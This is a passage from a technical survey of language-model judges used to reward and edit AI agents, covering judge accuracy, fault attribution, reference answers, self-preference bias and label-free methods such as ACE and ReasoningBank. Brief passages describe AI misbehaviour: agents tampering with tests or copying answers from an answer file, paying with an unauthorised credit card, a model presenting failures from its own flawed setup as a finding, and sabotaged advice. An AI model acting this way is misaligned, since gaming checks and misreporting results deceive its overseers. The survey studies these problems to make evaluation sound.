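1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the quality verdict, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/100) ≈ 0.06, so the true agreement probably lies between 83% and 95%. For utility, the margin is about 8 points, so the range is 73% to 89%. Halving these margins would take 400 traces.

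The agent gets the full reward only if all three verdicts are positive, so it also matters how often the judge gets all three right. If its mistakes overlapped as much as possible, it would get all three right on 81 of the 100 traces. If they never overlapped, it would do so on only 100 − 11 − 17 − 19 = 53. Some of these mistakes don't change the reward, but the reward may still be less accurate than any single verdict.

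Judges are more reliable when each verdict concerns one specific requirement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that have to respect a user's preferences, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the criteria across 100 traces. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 on individual subgoals, where 1 is perfect agreement. That range is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every case the human found ambiguous as agreement.

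The largest test of this kind is *OSWorld-Pro*, which has 2,814 subgoals. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second human. With nine subgoals per task and independent errors, the model would judge all nine correctly in only 58% of traces, and the human in 67%. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult traces, though. *iPrefBench* compared two judge models, which agreed on 95.9% of single criteria and 96.4% of overall verdicts, so disagreements there didn't accumulate.

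These agents operated screens or called tools, so the results may not apply to coding agents, whose traces are often longer and whose success depends on how the code behaves when run.

### Does a better trace judge train a better agent?

Wang, Gu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. In one run, the reward came from the benchmark's rule-based checker, which inspects the phone's state. In the other three, it came from their simple judge, with a different model each time. The table gives, in percent, the trained agent's best success rate on the easier tasks, followed by the reward source's agreement with human labels.

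| Source of the reward | Success rate after training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 54.6 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9 | 88.8 | 80.2 | 93.6 |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, and the agents ranked in the same order on the full set of 116 tasks. The checker's lead calls for some caution, because one agent trained on the checker's rewards and the same checker then graded the final agents. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison among the three judges.

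GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 approved fewer failed runs and its agent did slightly better. That fits the view that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives. The evidence is weak, though, because the agents' best results during training differed by 2.7 points, and the two tied on the full task set at the end of training. GPT-5-mini also had lower precision than GPT-5.2, yet its agent did better, so precision alone doesn't determine the outcome.

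A developer can reduce false positives by having several judges vote. With GPT-5-mini and all six methods, requiring three votes to accept a run gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while requiring five gave 95.1% precision and 67.4% recall. On the 931 traces, the stricter rule would cut the failed runs approved from about 51 to 17 but reject about 127 more successful runs.

### Finding the faulty step

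The backward pass depends on identifying which step caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this. They used Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best result was 53.5% accuracy for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, weren't good enough for practical use.

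Those models are now old, but *OSWorld-Pro* shows that judging single steps was still harder in 2026 than judging results. The judge answered four questions about each step of a run. The scores below are F1 out of 100, averaged over the possible answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
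| Is that subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge came close to the human on what the agent was attempting and whether it had finished, but did much worse on progress, the question most relevant to finding a fault. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that progress can be ambiguous, for example when a step adds both a feature and a bug to a program. But the human annotators agreed well on progress, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the gap.

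The low score for feasibility matters for text editing too. If a menu lacks an option, no change to the agent's prompt will help the agent find it. A judge that misses this will attribute the failure to the agent and recommend a useless edit. More reasoning made this error more common. Of the subgoals it assessed, GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7% impossible when it answered without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting, while humans called 15.3% impossible.

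Benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. Suppose the magazine agent's search leaves out the date the user asked for, and its answer step then makes one up. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) looks for the earliest critical error, which is the search. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure, so both steps would count. *TRAIL* (2025) covers errors in general. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), *TRAIL* marks 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace, each with a location, a category and a level of impact. The broader definitions suit language gradients better, because the backward pass produces advice for every step and both of the magazine agent's prompts need revision.

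People also find the task harder on long traces. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has human labels for the critical error in 486 failed runs. Annotator agreement was 0.91 on customer-service traces, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding traces, which averaged 120. Part of the difficulty is judging whether an early error led to a later one. For example, an agent may waste many steps early in a run and make a different mistake later. The waste is the critical error only if it plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the later mistake.

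Even a good score on such a benchmark can be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an average position of 0.98 for the decisive step in its pooled agent runs, where 0 is the first step and 1 is the last. A program that always names the last step would therefore score well without reading the trace. Any guess is correct when a trace contains only one action, as in 14 of 34 failed runs on airline tasks. A judge that locates faults should be compared with the better of "always first" and "always last" on the same data.

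*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes prompted judges as expensive and potentially unreliable on long traces, and labels for training a specialised model as costly and often ambiguous. Chu and colleagues' hint test avoids some of this uncertainty, but its extra runs cost more than reading the trace.

### Judges that gather evidence

Some of the information a judge needs isn't in the trace. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, point out that the screen an agent sees leaves out files, databases and other hidden parts of the environment. For example, the booking agent's trace can't show whether the reservation exists.

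One solution is to add the missing evidence to the template. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, also gives the judge a list of database changes made during the run. The judge can compare these changes with the task's completion criteria and look in the trace for the cause of any difference. If the booking agent claimed to have made a booking but the list was empty, the judge could tell that the claim was false.

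A judge can also interact with the environment to collect evidence. Wang, Gu and colleagues name two systems that work this way, ProRe and VAGEN. After the booking agent finishes, the judge could open the reservations page and look for the flight. Another option is to require the agent to supply proof, for instance by saving a screenshot of that page before it stops. The judge then has much less to read, but the agent selects the evidence, so the template should specify what counts as proof.

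The errors in MobileJudgeBench give a rough idea of how much a judge could gain by inspecting the phone. Of the 48 traces that most methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, eight were surface matches and seven involved a change that no screenshot showed. If inspection resolved all 15, it would remove about a third of these errors. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 17 of the 78 such traces, or about a fifth, were surface matches. Inspection would help less with missed constraints, because a judge that overlooks the word "nearest" won't check the distance.

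Inspection also has to happen before anything else changes the environment. On Beechey and colleagues' phones, the next run could undo or duplicate the result, and the judge could itself change something by tapping the wrong button. A judge that inspects the phone still has to read the trace, because a dark theme left on by an earlier run looks the same as one the agent has just turned on.

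## How much does a correct answer help the judge?

When its template includes the correct answer, a current judge makes almost no mistakes grading responses to questions that have a definite answer. Without the correct answer, it makes many more, mostly on questions it could not have answered itself.

### What "supervised" means

In the method of Zhou and colleagues, "supervised" and "unsupervised" training differ only in whether the judge's prompt includes the label.

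A judge receives the label as text among other text, so it can misread the label, apply it too strictly or ignore it. In ordinary supervised learning, the label is a term in the loss formula, which always applies it in the same way.

Ordinary unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as groups of similar customers, and involves no right answer. An unsupervised judge still assesses whether the agent succeeded, so in effect it predicts the missing label. This is closer to self-training, where a model learns from model-predicted labels.

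The terms also describe only the template, so labels can still influence the result of training that counts as unsupervised. For example, a developer can train an agent with a label-free judge and then use labelled questions to choose the best version.

### Between a full answer and nothing

A reference answer is only one kind of outside information. The table gives illustrative cases.

| Outside information | What it can settle | What it leaves to the judge |
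|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether the magazine agent named *BUST* | Whether a different answer is also right, and how the agent got its answer |
| Test result | Whether a program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, readability, and whether the agent tampered with the tests |
| Final state of the environment | Whether the booking agent's reservation exists | Whether the agent did anything else it shouldn't have |
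| Reference trace | One series of steps that works | Whether the agent's different steps work too |
| Human-written rubric | What a good result must contain | Whether this result contains it |
| Error message | That a step failed, and often why | Whether the steps without errors did the right thing |
| Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The best information to give a judge depends on what the developer needs from the judge. For instance, an error message may be more useful than the correct answer for finding a faulty step.

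A rubric can direct the judge to a fault it would otherwise miss, even though it doesn't contain the answer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, using the requirements the group sets for its employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge without a rubric might accept that finding. A rubric item on whether the set-up could explain the failures would direct the judge to the token limit.

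### Is checking easier than doing?

The argument for giving the judge a label is that comparing a response with a correct answer is easier than solving the problem. The finance test in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how a two-year telephone lease affects the customer's accounts after nine months. The customer pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense is $7,875, because the accounting rule for such leases spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. A judge with this figure only has to look for it in the response, whereas a judge without it has to apply the rule itself and may otherwise accept $3,000, the amount paid so far.

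A label-free judge also tends to fail where the agent fails. Suppose the agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge would also answer 80 correctly on its own. If their errors are unrelated, the judge can correctly answer about 16 of the 20 questions the agent got wrong. If they fail on the same questions, it can answer none of those 20. An agent and a judge that use the same model are likely to be close to the second case.

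The argument for label-free judging is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* includes two linked MT-Bench questions that show when this is true. Both use the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The first asks for f(2), and checking an answer requires doing the calculation. The second asks for an x that makes f(x) zero. Finding one means solving a cubic equation, but checking x = 2 only requires confirming that 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Checking that no other real number works is harder, because it requires factoring the cubic into (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7) and showing that the second factor is never zero.

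An answer is easy to check when it gives the judge enough information to confirm it. For example, the judge can compare the names of a magazine's two founders with a page about the magazine. Checking is hard when the judge has to rule out alternatives. To confirm that exactly 37 studies meet some condition, the judge would have to look for studies the agent missed.

Research papers seem to be a partly favourable case for the judge. The newsletter *Five Hours To Decide Everything* describes a test in which Princeton researchers gave an AI system the central questions of unpublished projects and had the original scientists grade the results. The scientists rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The system's own reviewer had found the same flaws and rejected the drafts more than a dozen times. But the system added caveats instead of fixing the flaws, so accurate criticism did not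 produce a good paper.

Grading an answer can be harder than solving the problem, because a wrong answer can mislead the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives the example of an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve on its own. When GPT-4 graded other models' answers to that problem, it followed their mistakes.

### The same judge with and without the answer

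The 2023 paper also measured how much a reference answer helps. GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 judgements. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them with the ordinary prompt, 6 when it reasoned step by step, and 3 when it was given a reference answer. The sample was tiny and the model is now old, but larger studies have found the same pattern.

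Krumdick and colleagues had experts grade 1,200 responses from six models. The questions came from their own finance test and from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench. Five of the models then acted as judges, picking the correct response from a pair. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

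| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
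| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had got wrong itself. A human reference raised GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong, so its difficulty came mostly from not knowing the answers, rather than from the questions being harder to grade. The small Qwen judge with a human reference could outperform GPT-4o without one, so the reference could matter more than the size of the model.

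Each judge did better on the questions it could answer when it wrote its own answer first, perhaps because it was then harder to mislead. On the questions they couldn't answer, this made four of the five judges worse, since they compared the responses with their own mistakes. When the judges graded one response at a time, as a training loss usually does, their own answers had no consistent effect, but human references still helped every judge.

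All of these judges date from 2024. In a more recent test, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models as judges. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems, all using Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 responses. Each judge graded the responses in three ways: shown the correct answer, shown the material the system had retrieved, and shown neither.

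| Judge | Information | Cohen's κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
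| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus with neither aid still agreed with the true verdict on 84.9% of responses, which sounds much better than 0.557. But only 20.4% of the responses were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 79.6% of the time. Opus approved 23.0% of responses, and a judge that approved that share at random would agree with the truth in

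0.204 × 0.230 + 0.796 × 0.770 ≈ 0.660

of cases. Cohen's κ is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers, here (0.849 − 0.660)/(1 − 0.660) ≈ 0.56.

The retrieved passages barely helped Opus, because eight passages can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, its κ was at most 0.09 without the reference answer, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 with it. Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers when it had neither the passages nor the reference answer. A paper may report several cells, and a judge that sees a plausible figure of 16.5% can't tell whether it belongs to the best cell or to one made for comparison. The reference answer helps partly by showing which cell the question is about.

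One of the six systems answered by querying the database, and the judge could read its queries and their results. This case is the closest to an unsupervised judge reading an agent's trace. Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers when it had neither the correct answer nor the query logs and retrieved passages, 26.0% with the logs and passages, and 0.8% with the correct answer. The logs let it spot real faults, such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median. A trace that shows the mistake can therefore give the judge a good part of the help that a label would.

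With the logs, Opus also estimated that the database system was right 52.2% of the time, close to the true 52.6%. But it had accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. A developer who compared only the averages would think the judge was excellent, but training uses the individual verdicts, and about a quarter of those were wrong.

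The gap between 0.557 and 0.982 is probably close to the most that a label can help. Han and colleagues chose questions whose answers nobody could check by reading a few pages, and the judge with the answer also had the tolerance rule that defined a correct response, so it only had to apply that rule. But the test was easier for the label-free judge in one respect, because Opus was grading a much weaker model and not itself.

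A reference answer helps less when the judge already has good evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs of answers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the last gain arose because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference. The judge caught only slightly more invented answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the background knowledge (85.0%).

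The benefit also seems smaller on open-ended tasks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open judges agreed with each other on 76.6% of verdicts without references and 81.4% with them. Their average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and only 82.3% with a vote over five, so a single good reference provides most of the benefit.

### When the reference is wrong

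MT-Bench's own reference answers came from GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They then tested what faulty references do to a judge. People edited correct references so that they kept their style but contained a mistake, and the judges also received references to unrelated questions. These are the results for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

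| Reference | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, with a deliberate mistake | 0.21 |

The unrelated answer did no harm, presumably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant. The subtly wrong answer was much worse than no reference, mostly because it led the judges to mark correct responses as wrong. Judges occasionally noticed the mistake and overruled the reference, but a developer can't rely on that. In training, a wrong reference would penalise the agent for correct answers and reward it for making the same mistake.

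GPT-4o's verified answers worked almost as well as the human ones, so correctness matters more than who wrote the reference. Having a strong model write the first draft could save work, since experts spent about an hour writing, cleaning and checking each question and answer in the finance test. Somebody still has to verify the draft. If a weak model writes the reference and nobody checks it, the template still needs a reference for every question, but the judge makes the kinds of errors it would make without one.

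Computed labels can also be wrong. Han and colleagues found 13 records in the solar cell database with implausibly high efficiencies, most of them from papers on cells for indoor light. Six of the 755 correct answers depended on these records. Removing those six questions changed κ by at most 0.005, but six bad labels could matter in a small training set.

### Do models favour their own work?

Besides sharing the agent's gaps in knowledge, a judge that uses the same model might prefer the agent's answers because they resemble its own, a bias known as self-preference.

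Early evidence on whether judges favour their own answers was inconclusive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers by 10% compared with human graders, and the first Claude model by 25%, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself and the data were limited.

Recent studies differ on how widespread self-preference bias is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 were biased towards their own work, 9 were biased against it and 3 showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The studies used different measures and tasks, which may explain the different results.

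Much of what looks like self-preference may come from errors about the questions themselves. A model that gets a question wrong will later approve the same wrong answer, even without recognising it as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separated the two causes by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on those of similarly capable models. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed nearly 99% of the measured bias on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers.

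The remedy for a judge's bias toward its own answers depends on the cause. A correct reference supplies knowledge the judge lacks. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and that human references reduced this gap. It was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written itself. But references don't remove the bias completely. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge of text and images favoured its own output both with and without references.

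Hiding which model wrote each answer hardly reduces a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the author reduced the bias by about 8%. Removing the grading rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges, so the rubric wasn't the cause. The judges also favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. A developer without labels should therefore pick a judge from a different company's model family, and still compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

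### What a correct answer leaves open

A reference lists one or a few good answers, and the agent may find another. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared a reference-based judge with human annotators on 624 answers. The judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. A template can tell the judge to look for other evidence before it fails an answer that doesn't match.

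Agents' answers can reveal gaps in the references. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that on some questions many models gave the same answer, a valid synonym missing from the list. The benchmark's judge accepted differences in capital letters, hyphens and spaces but no synonyms, so it would have failed all of those models. Such agreement is a good reason to check the label, though it isn't proof, since models can share a mistake.

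An incomplete reference is a bigger problem when outputs are longer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested a judge on whether sentences were faithful to an article. The judge scored 0.552 when it was given a reference answer instead of the article, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither the article nor a reference. It rejected true sentences because the reference did not mention them.

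The rule for using the label also matters. An exact-match rule like that of Zhou and colleagues makes the score depend partly on form. The judge in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual questions, must ignore extra explanation when the core answer is correct. It would accept the wordy "BUST" reply and reject "Vogue", so its rule is safer than the generous one in *Mem0*. Long replies are still hard to grade under any such rule. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model's labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples, and verbose answers accounted for 22% of the disagreements.

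The most serious limit is that a label for the result doesn't cover how the agent reached it. If the magazine agent copied "BUST" from a file of the test's answers, its reply would still earn a 10. Checking the final state has the same weakness, since a booking agent may create the right reservation with a credit card it had no permission to use.

The judge can catch these cases only if it sees the trace and the template states the task's requirements, such as that the agent may use only the search tool or may not pay without asking. Putting the label in the same prompt may distract the judge from those requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge with both a reference and an article seemed to rely mainly on the reference. That test didn't involve forbidden actions, but it suggests using two calls. In the first, the judge compares the answer with the label. In the second,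 it checks the trace against the requirements without seeing the label. If the judge finds a violation, the program gives the run a 0, even when the answer is correct.

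## Do agents improve without labels when only their text is edited?

Agents often improve without labels, though usually less than with them, and on some tasks they get worse. The outcome depends on what other information the editor, the language model that edits the agent's text, receives. This evidence comes from methods that came after Zhou and colleagues' method, most of which add short written lessons to an agent's prompt or notes.

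### ACE: learning from what the tools return

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that builds a "playbook" of lessons for the agent to read before each task. A language model acting as the "Reflector" reads each run and explains what went wrong. The same model, acting as the "Curator", turns the explanation into new playbook entries, and ordinary code adds them without rewriting the old ones. This model also acts as the agent, so a stronger model can't pass its knowledge to a weaker one. Unlike GEPA, ACE doesn't test each new version on a validation set.

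The labelled and label-free versions differ in whether the Reflector sees the ground truth. In offline learning, ACE builds the playbook from training tasks and then takes the test. In online learning, it works through the test itself, answering each question before it learns from it. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Task | Before training | Offline, labels | Offline, no labels | Online, labels | Online, no labels |
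|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (average) | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | – | 59.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

AppWorld is a benchmark in which the agent writes code to operate apps such as Spotify and Venmo. Without labels, ACE kept 87% of the offline gain. The online run in the table started from a playbook built offline. A run that started from an empty playbook reached 56.1.

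However, the label-free agent on AppWorld still receives the results of running its code. If it calls a function wrongly, it gets an error message. If a function returns ID numbers instead of song titles, the Reflector can record that. This lesson is true whether or not the run succeeded, and it helps with every later task that uses the function.

Execution results don't reveal every mistake. In one example from the Reflector's prompt, an agent has to count a user's playlists but reads only the first ten pages of results. The code runs without an error, but the unit-test report shows that the expected count was 23 and the agent found 10. That report is ground truth, so a Reflector without labels doesn't get it and has to find the fixed limit in the code. This may be why most of the labels' advantage on AppWorld came from the harder half of the test.

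FiNER requires the model to label figures in financial documents with one of 139 categories, and no program returns an error when it picks the wrong one. Without labels, offline learning barely raised accuracy, and online learning lowered it by 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can degrade the playbook without reliable feedback.

On Formula, which tests financial calculations, online learning scored two points higher without labels than with them. The test seems to have 200 questions, because every Formula score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, so the difference would be only four questions. The large gain without labels is more surprising. The benchmark accepts only exact matches, so general advice about how to write the answer might explain part of the gain, but the paper doesn't test this.

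Other models show how much the value of labels varies. The table gives the offline gain in points, first with labels and then without.

| Model | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.0 and 14.8 | 7.6 and 0.4 | 18.0 and 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 and 4.8 | 7.2 and 3.1 | 17.0 and 12.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (easier half of AppWorld) | 6.0 and 7.1 | 7.5 and 4.7 | 11.5 and 3.5 |

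Label-free ACE lowered the score only for DeepSeek-V3.1 on FiNER, in online learning. The evidence of harm is stronger for Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older method that rewrites all its notes after each question. Without labels, it lowered the scores of all four models tested on FiNER by 2.4 to 10.8 points, and of all three tested on Formula by 4.0 to 5.5. Rewriting can lose useful notes, but that doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because the same method with labels improved DeepSeek-V3.1 by 3.5 points on FiNER and 2.0 on Formula.

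### Deliberately bad advice

Zhang and colleagues also tested how bad advice affects ACE. During offline learning on FiNER, they replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice.

| Harmful advice | Accuracy on FiNER |
|---|---|
| Never | 78.3 |
| Every 100 or 50 steps | 78.2 |
| Every 25 steps | 77.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 77.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 76.1 |
| Every step | 66.7 |
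| No training | 70.7 |

ACE fell below the untrained model only when all the advice was harmful. But the score without sabotage is the labelled version's, so when only some reflections were sabotaged, the others apparently still had the correct answers. Sabotaging one reflection in five lowered the score by 2.2 points, while removing the labels lowered it by 7.2. Occasional bad advice therefore seems a poor model of what a label-free Reflector does. A Reflector that misunderstands a category can give the same wrong advice every time the category comes up, and no later reflection corrects it.

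The Reflector's strength mattered less than the labels. When DeepSeek-V3.1 remained the agent and Curator, accuracy was 76.6 with GPT-OSS-120B as the Reflector and 78.5 with GPT-5.1.

### Training-Free GRPO: comparing several runs

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team that compares several attempts at each problem, as GRPO does, but expresses the comparison in words. The agent attempts each problem five times, and a language model summarises each attempt. The model then compares the summaries, explains why some attempts did better, and extracts a short lesson. It adds the lesson to a library, uses it to revise or delete an old one, or leaves the library unchanged. The labelled version learns only from groups that contain both good and bad attempts.

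The team trained an agent, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code, on 100 mathematics problems. Training went through the problems three times and cost about $18. They tested the agent on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 runs per problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Lessons the model wrote without attempting the problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
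| Five attempts, no correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| One attempt, nothing to compare | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts with correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Without answers, the agent kept about a quarter of the gain on the 2024 problems and a fifth on the 2025 ones. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the improvements are about 7 and 10 more correct answers out of 960. Gains this small could easily be chance, and the table has no error margins, although the Youtu-Agent team call the label-free result robust.

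The correct answers and the comparison worked much better together than apart. On the 2025 problems, comparing attempts without answers added 1.0 point, and using answers with only one attempt per problem added 1.4, but the full method added 5.4. This is probably because the answers show which attempts succeeded, and the comparison shows what those attempts did differently.

When the correct answer is missing, agreement between attempts can partly replace it. Suppose five attempts at a problem give 204, 204, 204, 210 and 187. The model can assume that 204 is right and look for the step where the other two attempts went wrong. The team describe this as implicit majority voting, combined with the model's own judgement of the attempts.

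Voting helps most when the agent is already good. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being right, at least three of five will be right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the figure falls to 32%. The right answer can still win with two votes if the wrong answers all differ, but attempts by the same model often share a mistake. If all five give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

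A smaller test used a subset of WebWalkerQA, whose questions require browsing websites. The agent scored 66.7% both before training and after training without answers, and 68.6% after training with answers. These percentages are consistent with a set of 51 questions, which would mean that the agent trained with answers got one more question right. The test is too small to show whether labels help.

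### ReasoningBank: learning from a judge's verdicts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompted judge to label each run a success or a failure without a reference answer, whereas ACE's Reflector doesn't have to give a verdict. The judge reads the task, the trace, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. An editor then extracts strategies worth repeating from successful runs and lessons about what to avoid from failed ones. For a new task, the system looks up strategies and lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's prompt.

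The judge, the editor and the agent all use the same model. On 684 web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, it rose by 4.6 points with Flash and 3.4 with Pro.

Lessons from failed runs contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successful and failed runs.

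**How accurate must the judge be?** On the shopping tasks, the Flash judge's verdicts were right 72.7% of the time. To test how much accuracy matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with the true labels and randomly flipped up to half of them, simulating accuracies from 50% to 100%. The agent's success rate was similar at accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest at 100%.

The verdict may matter so little because the editor also reads the trace, where it can find something useful even if the judge wrongly fails a good run. But random flips do less harm than a repeated misreading, which would fill the memory with lessons that recommend the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the method can withstand scattered errors, but it doesn't show that a judge with 70% accuracy is good enough.

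In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how models grade the answers they store. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. Having other models regrade Haiku's answers helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Scores from a checker that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for the largest GPT-5.4 model.

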